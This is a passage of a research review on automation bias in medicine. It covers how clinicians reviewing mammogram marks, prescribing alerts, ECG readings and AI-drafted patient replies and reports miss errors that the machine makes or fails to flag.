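Such counts depend on the setting, as an earlier Dutch study shows. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) examined 106,093 screens from years when the second reader could see the first verdict and the pair discussed disagreements. The second reader added only 37 cancers. Blinding can't explain all of the later increase, because the programme had also switched from film to digital images and begun recalling women much more readily. The second readers in the earlier study had also tried not to look at the first verdict before making up their minds, though Duijm and colleagues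 acknowledge that it may have influenced them anyway.

### Whether tired readers miss the same cancers

The English data on blinding come from CO-OPS, a randomised trial designed to test whether fatigue causes two readers to miss the same cancers. Readers in England work through mammograms in batches, normally in the same order. If their attention fades towards the end, both will be least alert for the same women. Reversing the order for one reader should mean that at least one of them is fresh for each woman.

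Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, ran the trial at 46 centres with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned each of 37,688 batches to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. The typical batch contained 35 women.

Reversing the order had no detectable effect. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. Recall rates were 4.14% and 4.17%, and the two readers disagreed on 3.43% and 3.48% of women. The result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see the first verdict, so visible verdicts do not explain the lack of a benefit. Readers did not follow the planned procedure for about 13% of women in the opposite-order group, which might have hidden a very small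 effect.

A follow-up by Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, covered longer sessions, in which readers assessed as many as 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. The readers' sensitivity did not fall. They sped up from 74 seconds per woman to 55 and recalled fewer healthy women.

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge took from laboratory work does not seem to apply to this task. Screening readers set their own pace and decide when to rest, while someone watching a display has to wait for a signal. The trial provides little evidence about the separate finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare, because cancers were rare throughout each batch.

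CO-OPS did not randomise blinding. The researchers thought it impossible to restrict readers' access to computer and paper notes without compromising patient safety.

### Double reading outside mammography

Evidence from other kinds of imaging is more limited. *Evaluation of the effect of double reporting on test accuracy* (Pow, Mello-Thoms and Brennan, 2016) notes that specialists generally consider independent double reading the most effective form, but that studies of brain, chest and digestive-tract imaging have been small.

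*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies and excludes mammography and screening. The rate of significant disagreement ranged from 0.4%, for emergency head scans, to 22%, for children's scans reviewed by a specialist at a children's hospital. A disagreement is not always an error by the first reader. Many of the studies with a specialist second reader also treated that specialist's opinion as the correct answer, which makes the first readers look worse.

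Geijer and Geijer mainly wanted to know what happens when a second radiologist sees the first report before it becomes final, a position close to that of a doctor reviewing an AI draft. Only two of the 46 studies came close to testing this. In one, a second radiologist disagreed with the report on 30% of 512 scans of injured patients, but care changed for only 2.3%. In the other, radiologists re-read the scans of 143 cancer patients and disagreed substantially on 17%, and treatment changed for 3%.

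Another study in the review compared ways of combining two opinions on 100 chest X-rays. Single readers detected 33% of lung cancers, pairs reading independently 46%, and pairs who had to reach a consensus 37%. The independent pairs also raised more false alarms. Either reader in an independent pair could flag a case alone, which probably explains part of these pairs' higher detection rate.

The gap between blinded and open reading was much larger in a meta-analysis of CT scans than in the English screening records. According to Health Imaging's *Reference ranges identified for discrepancy rates in adult CT studies*, radiologists checking the original report's findings reported a major discrepancy in 12.1% of cases when they were blind to that report and in 2% when they could see it. These figures come from different studies with different patients, so blinding may account for only part of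 the gap.

### What carries over to AI-prepared work

The closest parallel is an AI that gives a verdict on an image before a person does. If the person can see the AI's verdict, the two are likely to agree more often, even if neither becomes more accurate. A hospital that orders a further check only when they disagree would then order fewer checks, and no one could tell from its records that anything was wrong.

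The English figures also suggest that reviewers who can see a verdict do not necessarily agree with it. Second readers who could see the first verdict still disagreed with about a third of the recalls. But they worked under favourable conditions. They had to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, they regularly learned which cancers they had missed, and they could disagree easily because doing so only sent the case to a colleague. A doctor who rejects an AI's draft usually has no arbiter to pass it to and must write the reply personally, and so may be more tempted to agree.

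De Vries and colleagues expect that an AI's opinion would influence human readers too, but records of two people working together can't show how strong that influence would be compared with a colleague's. The Scottish readers seem to have deferred to experience, and an AI has no comparable standing. Some doctors might trust it more than any colleague, and others might discount it.

The screening studies also provide almost no evidence about missing context, because both readers have the images. If a doctor reviewing an AI's draft doesn't know that the patient takes warfarin, hiding the draft won't supply that fact. Blinding also adds much less work in screening, where an independent reading takes about a minute. A doctor who writes a full reply before looking at the AI's draft has already done most of the work that the draft could have saved.

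## Experiments that give clinicians wrong machine advice

Researchers can measure how much wrong machine advice misleads clinicians by having them judge the same cases with and without it. If clinicians find a cancer when they work alone but miss it after software fails to mark it, a lack of context can't explain the difference, because they saw the same images both times.

### Early software that marked mammograms

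*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) built on an English trial of *computer-aided detection* (CAD), the mammogram-marking software that Strigini and colleagues modelled. In the trial, 50 readers each judged 180 cases with and without the software, and it made no clear difference to their average sensitivity or specificity. But the trial included few cancers that the software had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. The software marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and put no marks on the other 9.

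Twenty readers from the trial judged the new set with the software's marks. They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software.

| | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
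| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap between readers with and without the software is largest for cancers with no marks. Some of these were probably invisible on the images. Six senior readers reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was, and their comments led the researchers to class six cancers as undetectable. Excluding those six cancers, readers with the software recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%. Missing information therefore explains some misses in both groups, but not the gap between them.

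The two groups may have differed in other ways, because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results and could not assign readers at random. But the groups had similar experience and qualifications, and a general difference in skill would not explain why the gap was widest where the software flagged nothing.

The readers had some reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. In an earlier evaluation, the software marked about 90% of cancers and placed about two marks on the average case, so an image without marks was fairly unusual. Each 60-case set in the original trial had only one or two cancers without marks. The new set had nine, and nobody told the readers that the software would do worse. Only ten of them returned a questionnaire afterwards, but five of them thought the marks had been more useful than before, because fewer were distracting.

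Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the missing marks could have lowered detection in two ways. Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something doubtful and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The software's makers intended it only to help readers find suspicious areas, not to help them judge what they had found.

*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) later reanalysed the original trial's data by reader skill and cancer difficulty. For the 44 less skilled readers, the software raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points. The second result rests on only 90 pairs of readings, and the researchers chose the cut-offs for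 skill and difficulty after looking at the data. Even so, a hospital that tested the software only on its average reader and average case would have missed both effects.

### Wrong suggestions from AI

Newer software often gives an assessment as well as a mark. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

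Accuracy fell sharply at every level of experience, according to the figures that Sánchez reports:

| | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are larger than the harm done by the wrong suggestions alone, because the radiologists in both columns saw a suggestion, and correct suggestions probably helped them. If inexperienced radiologists working alone had chosen the right category 60% of the time, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and correct ones would have raised it by 20.

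The images seem to have contained enough information to reject the wrong suggestions, since the very experienced radiologists did so almost half the time. Lack of knowledge plausibly explains part of the least experienced radiologists' failure to reject them. All three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so that accuracy did not predict how much they would differ when it was wrong.

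#### Cancers that the AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared reading with and without a commercial AI. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with it. The AI marked any area it gave a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

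The median reader found 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed (about 10) when working alone, and 39% (five or six) when using the AI. The readers had already shown that they could find most of these cancers from the images, so the additional misses can't have come from missing context.

By contrast, readers did better with the AI on the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked. Median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, meaning that readers recalled fewer of these healthy women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a mammogram that may help explain this. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone. The AI put three marks on the images, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and just two readers still wanted to recall the woman after seeing them. A low score beside a mark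 may reassure a reader who was already worried about that area.

Readers may simply have become less willing to recall anyone, which could also explain both results. With the AI, they recalled fewer healthy women as well as fewer women with cancer. Everyone read without AI first, so the AI's influence can't be fully separated from other changes between the two sessions. In Alberdi and colleagues' data, readers with the software also recalled fewer women in all five groups. But the drop was about twice as large for unmarked cancers as for the next most affected group, so a general reluctance to recall would not account for all of it.

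The eye-tracking results suggest that readers searched a little less. On the cancers that the AI missed, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. On the false alarms, their pauses were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers attributing the undetected cancers to reduced search effort.

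That may be only part of the explanation. The first difference amounts to about one fewer pause in 30 seconds of reading, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. Such a small average change could still matter a lot if readers skipped the spot where the cancer was. But some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, which is the second of the two routes that Alberdi and colleagues proposed. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports direct evidence for that route. In one of its experiments, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the software had marked the wrong place, although the same laboratory has not always found this.

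#### A study in which AI helped

A Dutch-led experiment by Jessie Gommers and colleagues had a more encouraging result. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports that 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, more accurately with AI than without it.

Average sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not clearly change. Accuracy can still improve because the researchers also measured it across all possible cut-offs for recalling a woman. A reader does better on that measure by becoming more suspicious of a cancer in a woman they would have recalled anyway, even though her care stays the same. The benefit to patients is therefore less certain than the headline result suggests.

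When the radiologists had the AI, they looked longer at the areas that contained cancer and covered less of the breast overall, according to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. Gommers suggests that low AI scores reassured readers and helped them move faster through normal cases. Taib and colleagues saw much the same behaviour as a danger. Looking mainly where the AI points is efficient when the cancer is there, but readers risk missing a cancer elsewhere.

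In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane contrasts the findings of Taib and colleagues with a study published a week later, in which AI helped general radiologists find more cancers. Pesapane attributes the difference to who was reading beside the AI. A simpler explanation is that the studies measured different things. Taib and colleagues' main result concerns only cancers that the AI missed, while a study of AI's average effect also includes the cancers it found.

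Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and that leaving them unmarked lowers readers' sensitivity on those cancers by 32 percentage points. That lowers sensitivity across all cancers by 3.2 points. The AI would still help overall if its marks raised sensitivity on the other 90% by more than about 3.6 points, but readers would be a weak safeguard against the AI's misses.

### Alerts about prescriptions

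Lyell and colleagues gave 120 medical students nine prescribing tasks, each with a short patient history and a list of drugs to prescribe. One drug on each list was clearly unsafe for that patient. In a third of the tasks, the software had no alerts, and the students knew this. In another third, it correctly warned about the unsafe drug. In the rest, it failed to warn about the unsafe drug and falsely warned about a safe one.

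Without alerts, students failed to correct 49.1% of the dangerous prescriptions. The share was 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% when the software warned about the wrong drug. Students left out the safe drug 7.4% of the time without alerts, but 64.3% of the time when the software falsely warned about it.

The students could consult a drug reference throughout, so missing context can't explain their failures, although inexperience might explain some of them. Even without misleading advice, they missed 49.1% of the dangerous prescriptions.

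Longer cases and interruptions made no clear difference to how often the wrong advice misled students. But even without alerts, students missed about as many errors in the long cases as in the short ones, so the long cases may not have been much harder.

Software like this can still help on balance. If students always behaved as they did here, and the software warned about a share *p* of dangerous prescriptions, they would miss

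8.3% × *p* + 77.8% × (1 − *p*)

of them. That is lower than 49.1% whenever *p* is above about 41%. The calculation leaves out the safe drugs that patients would lose because of false alerts. It also assumes that students would trust good and bad software equally.

#### Wrong prompts and absent prompts

The results for mammograms and prescriptions differ. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for people working without the machine, and the second is for people using it when it made the mistake named in the column heading.

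| | Real problem missed when the machine was silent | Unnecessary action when the machine raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues (cancers missed; healthy women recalled) | 54% → 79% | 13% → 8% |
| Taib and colleagues (the same, median reader) | 29% → 61% | 79% → 61% |
| Lyell and colleagues (unsafe drug prescribed; safe drug left out) | 49% → 78% | 7% → 64% |

When the machine failed to flag a problem, misses increased by roughly 25 to 32 percentage points in all three experiments. Its false alarms did not increase unnecessary recalls in the two mammogram experiments, but they had a very large effect on the students.

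One likely reason is that a mark on an image is quick to check. The prescribing alert described a supposed problem with the drug, and a student had to look the drug up to discover that the problem didn't exist. Experience with the software may also matter. Readers of mammograms had seen many false marks, while the researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate. The students may also have felt that leaving out a drug was safer, although the patients needed the drugs.

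However, false marks on mammograms can sometimes do harm. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected the AI's false alarms for 29 of 46 large harmless calcium deposits (63%) and 81 of 177 small ones (46%), but for only 9 of 42 harmless masses (21%). A harmless mass can look much like a cancer, so readers might have made some of these errors without the AI. Patterson and Kunar (2024) also note in *The message matters* that both misses and false alarms rose in earlier experiments when the software failed.

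The table's figures for the prescribing study don't isolate the harm from the software's silence, because whenever the software missed the dangerous drug, it also gave a false warning about another one. Students who had dealt with that warning may have felt that the problem was solved and stopped looking, so the false warning could explain some of the increase from 49% to 78%. Separating the two effects would require a version of the experiment in which the software missed the dangerous drug without giving a false warning.

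In an AI-written draft, the counterpart of an unmarked cancer is a missing-content error, which gives the doctor no claim to check.

### Computer-read heart tracings

Machines that record an *electrocardiogram* (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, often print a computer's interpretation on the same page. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) tested what happens when that interpretation is wrong. At teaching conferences, 105 hospital doctors in training heard a brief case and received the same ECG. Some copies included a computer interpretation that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, while the others had no interpretation.

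The false reading had no clear effect on how the doctors interpreted the tracing. But 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not. Even among doctors who thought the tracing showed ischaemia, 54% of those who saw the computer's reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not. Perhaps the printed reading made them more confident in a conclusion they had also reached themselves.

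Both groups had the same tracing and heard the same case, so missing context can't explain the difference. The doctors' interpretations showed no influence from the machine, so measuring review only by whether they agreed with it would have missed the change in their treatment decisions. The experiment used a single ECG, however, and another tracing might have produced a different result.

### How often people abandon a correct answer

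Another way to study wrong advice is to ask people for their own answer, show them the machine's, and see whether they change their minds. This identifies the people who had the right answer and gave it up. Neither missing information nor lack of skill is a good explanation for their error.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of 74 papers found that automation bias was a "fairly robust and generic effect" across fields, as *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* notes. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians dropped their own correct decisions and followed wrong advice in 6% of cases.

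This 6% is a share of all cases, so it can't be compared directly with the larger drops in the mammogram experiments. Suppose clinicians judge 100 cases and the advice is wrong in 25. They get 18 of those 25 right at first, then switch to the wrong answer in 6. Those 6 are 6% of all cases but a third of the cases in which wrong advice contradicted a correct judgement. People who have already committed to an answer may also be harder to sway than those who see the machine's answer first.

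In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people who interpreted X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after seeing correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after seeing incorrect feedback. Students gained almost as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6 points). These are net changes, so the share of people who abandoned a correct answer may have been higher than the drop in accuracy, with others switching from a wrong answer to the correct one.

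Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. The screening records left open whether an AI's verdict would sway a second reader as much as a colleague's does. This experiment suggests that it can, at least when the colleague is presented as an expert.

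### Wrong diagnoses

The largest of these experiments tested whether clinicians could recognise an AI that had learned a bad rule. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause.

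The clinicians judged two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions. In three of those six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, one biased prediction cancels the benefit of about four ordinary ones.

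Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For a biased model, the overlay might highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in an elderly patient. The explanations did little to protect clinicians from the biased models, and accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. That was 2.3 points less than the fall without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better).

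The clinicians had the same kinds of patient information in every case, and with it they reached 73.0% accuracy without AI. Missing patient information therefore can't explain the additional errors. But many clinicians may have known too little about the AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds did not know an AI could be systematically biased against or towards certain groups of patients. Clinicians who don't know what a biased model looks like can't recognize a highlighted bone as a warning.

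#### Doctors with training in AI

Doctors who understand AI's weaknesses might do better. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, the doctors worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. They were free to consult conventional reference sources and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

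Half the doctors received the model's six recommendations unchanged, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three. Other doctors, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the participants on their list of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed. The average score was 84.9% with the unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. Participants' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

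These averages probably understate the effect of each planted error, because three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the doctors did equally well on those three, the whole 11.6-point difference in scores came from the other three cases, where the difference would be about 23 points. This estimate would change somewhat if spotting one error also made doctors suspicious of the sound recommendations.

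The doctors had the full written cases and could look things up, so those given flawed recommendations had the same means of finding the right diagnosis as the other group. But they had only about 12 minutes per case, so some may have lacked the time, rather than the context, to check the recommendation thoroughly.

The trial shows that a 20-hour course did not make doctors immune to flawed recommendations. As Sánchez points out, it can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed recommendations did better or worse than they would have with none.

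### From experiments to clinics

The machines in these experiments were wrong far more often than a clinic would accept. The AI's suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main set of mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study and in nearly half the cases that Taib and colleagues used. It is hard to tell whether such high error rates exaggerate how much wrong advice misleads clinicians. Lyell and colleagues cite research on monitoring tasks in which people relied more on highly accurate automation, so each of a reliable AI's rare mistakes might mislead people more. On the other hand, the experiments sometimes built up trust, for example with ten correct suggestions, and then abruptly gave wrong ones, whereas a clinician who has used an AI for a year may have learned where it tends to fail.

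Patients faced no consequences in either condition, so low stakes alone can't explain why people did worse with wrong advice than without it. But people who aren't very motivated may be more willing to use a machine's advice as a shortcut.

Several of the experiments were small, and some participants lacked relevant experience. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment had little experience of prescribing, and the ten readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment had little experience of AI. The size of any one effect is therefore uncertain, but the direction is better supported, because wrong advice led to worse decisions among students, trainees and specialists, and with both real and simulated systems.

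Medical records from real patients provide a partial check on these experiments. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG machine had reported one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. The computer was wrong about 89 of them (9%). Doctors corrected 53 of those errors (60%) and let 36 stand. Twelve patients received blood thinners they did not need. *Black Box Warning* cites another study in which doctors accepted a false computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment.

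These doctors had the tracing in front of them and were treating real patients, and the computer was right about 91% of the time in the Swedish study, so neither low stakes nor an artificially high error rate explains the misses. But no doctors read the same tracings unaided for comparison, and some of the 36 tracings may have been hard enough to mislead a doctor even without the computer's reading.

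## Experiments with AI-written drafts that contain planted errors

When software marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist still has to decide whether to recall the woman. An AI-drafted reply to a patient, by contrast, goes out as written unless the doctor changes it. The draft also affects what the doctor reads and in what order, because checking it means reading through finished sentences that may never mention the symptom that matters.

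### Twenty doctors and four faulty replies

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in such drafts, in a simulation that *npj Digital Medicine* published in April 2025. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington received 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply. They could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

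| Error in the draft | Type of error | What a doctor needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medication | Wrong content | Knowledge of drug names, or the correct name in the message or record |
| Outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination | Wrong content | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Missing content | The symptoms in the message, and knowledge of what they can mean |
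| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis dismissed as a stomach bug | Mainly missing content | The symptoms in the message, and knowledge of what they can mean |

Biro and colleagues classified the errors as objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The last two columns are inferences from the short published descriptions.

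For each error, 5 to 7 of the 20 physicians (25% to 35%) caught it. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four, and that may have been luck. If every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one of the 20 caught them all.

The child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that occurs when the body has too little insulin. Like a stomach virus, it can cause vomiting and stomach pain, but it can also cause intense thirst, frequent urination and fast, deep breathing. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. A doctor could agree with every sentence of it, because it may all be sound advice for a child with a virus. To catch the error, the doctor has to reread the message, consider what else could explain the symptoms, and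 tell the family to get emergency care. Only five of the 20 physicians caught it.

Missing context probably doesn't explain most of these failures. Medical Economics describes the child as showing textbook signs, which were presumably in the message, and a doctor can look up vaccination guidance. The medication error may be an exception, because if the typo produced the name of another real drug, the doctor would have needed to know which one the patient takes.

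#### Edits that left the error in place

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 failed to correct each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft without fully correcting the error. A clinic that counted edited drafts as properly reviewed would have missed these failures.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. These opinions weren't unreasonable, since most of the drafts were sound, but a clinic can learn very little from them about how many errors its doctors catch.

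The experiment can't show how much of the problem came from the drafts, because no group of physicians answered the same messages without AI drafts. Some might have missed the blood clot anyway. The published figures also don't give the share of correct drafts that physicians made worse.

Doctors at work might catch a larger share of errors because they know the patient, or a smaller share because faulty drafts are probably rarer than in the experiment, where 22% were faulty. Biro and colleagues suggest that even at that rate, the many sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

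### The same doctors with and without a draft

*The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that compared replies doctors wrote on their own with AI drafts they edited. OpenAI's GPT-4 invented 100 cancer patients and a question from each, and an oncologist checked them. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 of the questions, then edited GPT-4's replies to the same questions until they considered them fit to send.

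The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's unedited drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Chen and colleagues also sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as self-care advice or an instruction to come in urgently. The mix of content in the edited drafts differed clearly from that in the oncologists' own replies, but not detectably from that in the unedited drafts.

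GPT-4's drafts gave more education and self-care advice than the oncologists' own replies, but were less likely to tell patients to come in for an examination. If the edited replies followed the drafts in this too, some patients would not have been told to come in, even though the same oncologist had told them to when writing alone.

The researchers planted no errors, but the oncologists judged that GPT-4's unedited drafts risked severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and death in one. Mass General Brigham, the health system where the researchers work, says the usual reason was that the draft didn't tell the patient to seek care immediately. Two of the errors in Biro and colleagues' experiment were of this type.

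A more favourable explanation for the resemblance is that doctors who answer in 34 words may leave out useful advice because they lack the time to write it, and may be glad to keep it when a draft includes it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this benefit but suspect that the oncologists also adopted the model's assessment of the case. They point out that two oncologists answering the same question agreed with each other much more when they had a draft than when they didn't (0.52 against 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is weak evidence of deference, because two careful reviewers who start from the same text will also keep much of it.

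The oncologists kept most of the draft even though they had already answered each question themselves. They didn't know who had written it, and in 31% of cases they thought a person had, so trust in AI can't fully explain why they kept so much. Reviewers may find it hard to depart from a finished text, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Wrong statements and missing ones

Drawing on Biro and colleagues' experiment, Fox and colleagues suggested that AI reviewers, but not human ones, may be especially weak at noticing omissions. In that experiment, physicians corrected roughly a quarter to a third of each type of error. But with 20 physicians and about two drafts of each kind, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference between error types. By contrast, Topaz, an expert quoted in The Hospitalist, warns that omissions in clinical notes are harder to spot than fabrications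 because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

Both may be right about different omissions. Primary care doctors learn to look for blood clots and ketoacidosis, and neither planted omission seems to have depended on a fact specific to one patient, such as the warfarin in the earlier example.

Researchers also find omissions hard to plant. Clinical notes repeat information, so deleting a sentence often leaves the fact elsewhere in the note. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks.

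Even in real notes, deciding whether a missing fact is an error takes judgement, since a good note leaves many things out. *One note in three* confirmed only 6.1% of its 1,284 suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. Additions and wrong statements made up 62.8% of its confirmed errors, whereas earlier audits had found mostly omissions. Omissions may also be less dangerous on average. *For the record* reports that 16.7% of omissions in AI-written notes could cause major harm if uncorrected, compared with 44% of invented statements. Reviewers could therefore have a high overall catch rate and still miss the most harmful errors.

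#### Notes of consultations

The most encouraging result for human review comes from *For the record*, which reports that review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Much of the difference from Biro and colleagues' result may be due to the kind of error. A misheard word often makes its sentence odd, while the reply about the stomach virus was fluent and plausible. Reviewers who find errors in most notes also have good reason to keep looking.

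The errors that doctors report in AI-written notes are not enough to estimate what share of the errors they catch. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software that drafts a note from the conversation with the patient, and they rated 356 of the 7,545 notes for errors. Their ratings can show which kinds of error they noticed, but don't include any errors they overlooked.

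Doctors have an advantage in checking AI-written notes of their consultations because they were in the room and may remember what the patient said, but this doesn't help if they heard the wrong thing. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers scripted five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, with 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes. They tested whether the software carried the mistakes into its notes, not whether doctors would catch them. But a doctor who speaks no Spanish and heard a mistranslated symptom would have little reason to question a note that repeated it.

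### Draft reports on chest scans

Radiologists reviewing a draft report have the scan in front of them, so they can check most of the draft's statements against it. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI drafts would save time without making reports worse. One qualified radiologist and two in training reported on 20 chest CT scans. They started half their reports from a simulated AI draft and half from a standard template describing a normal chest. To make the drafts, the researchers had GPT-4 insert findings from the original reports into the template. In half the cases, they also had it introduce one to three errors, such as a false or missing finding.

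The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with a template to 435 seconds with a draft. An independent radiologist counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 with templates.

Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts can speed up reporting while maintaining accuracy. The averages correspond to only 8 errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 in 29 with templates. By a rough calculation that treats the errors as independent, the true error rate with drafts could be anywhere from about 70% lower to 75% higher than with templates. The experiment found no sign that drafts increased errors, but it was too small to rule out a substantial increase. The time savings also varied by reader, with one reader's average time falling from 717 seconds to 398 and another's rising from 947 to 1,015. Four of the seven researchers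 work part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

The study compared AI drafts with a template pre-filled with normal findings. If a radiologist using the template overlooks a tumour, the signed report calls the chest normal. A draft that correctly mentions the tumour prevents that mistake, even if the radiologist then misses something else. Drafts might compare less well with reports that radiologists dictate without a template.

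The platform also highlighted abnormal findings in the drafts, whether or not they were correct. This probably helped readers check false findings, but nothing drew their attention to findings the draft had left out. Acosta and colleagues do not report separate results for false and missing findings.

They also give no catch rate, and readers can't calculate one from the number of errors left in the reports, because some planted errors may have stayed in a report without counting as clinically significant. In *RadMatch* (2026), a paper on scoring radiology reports, the researchers intended every planted error to be significant, but radiologists judged 71% of the false findings insignificant.

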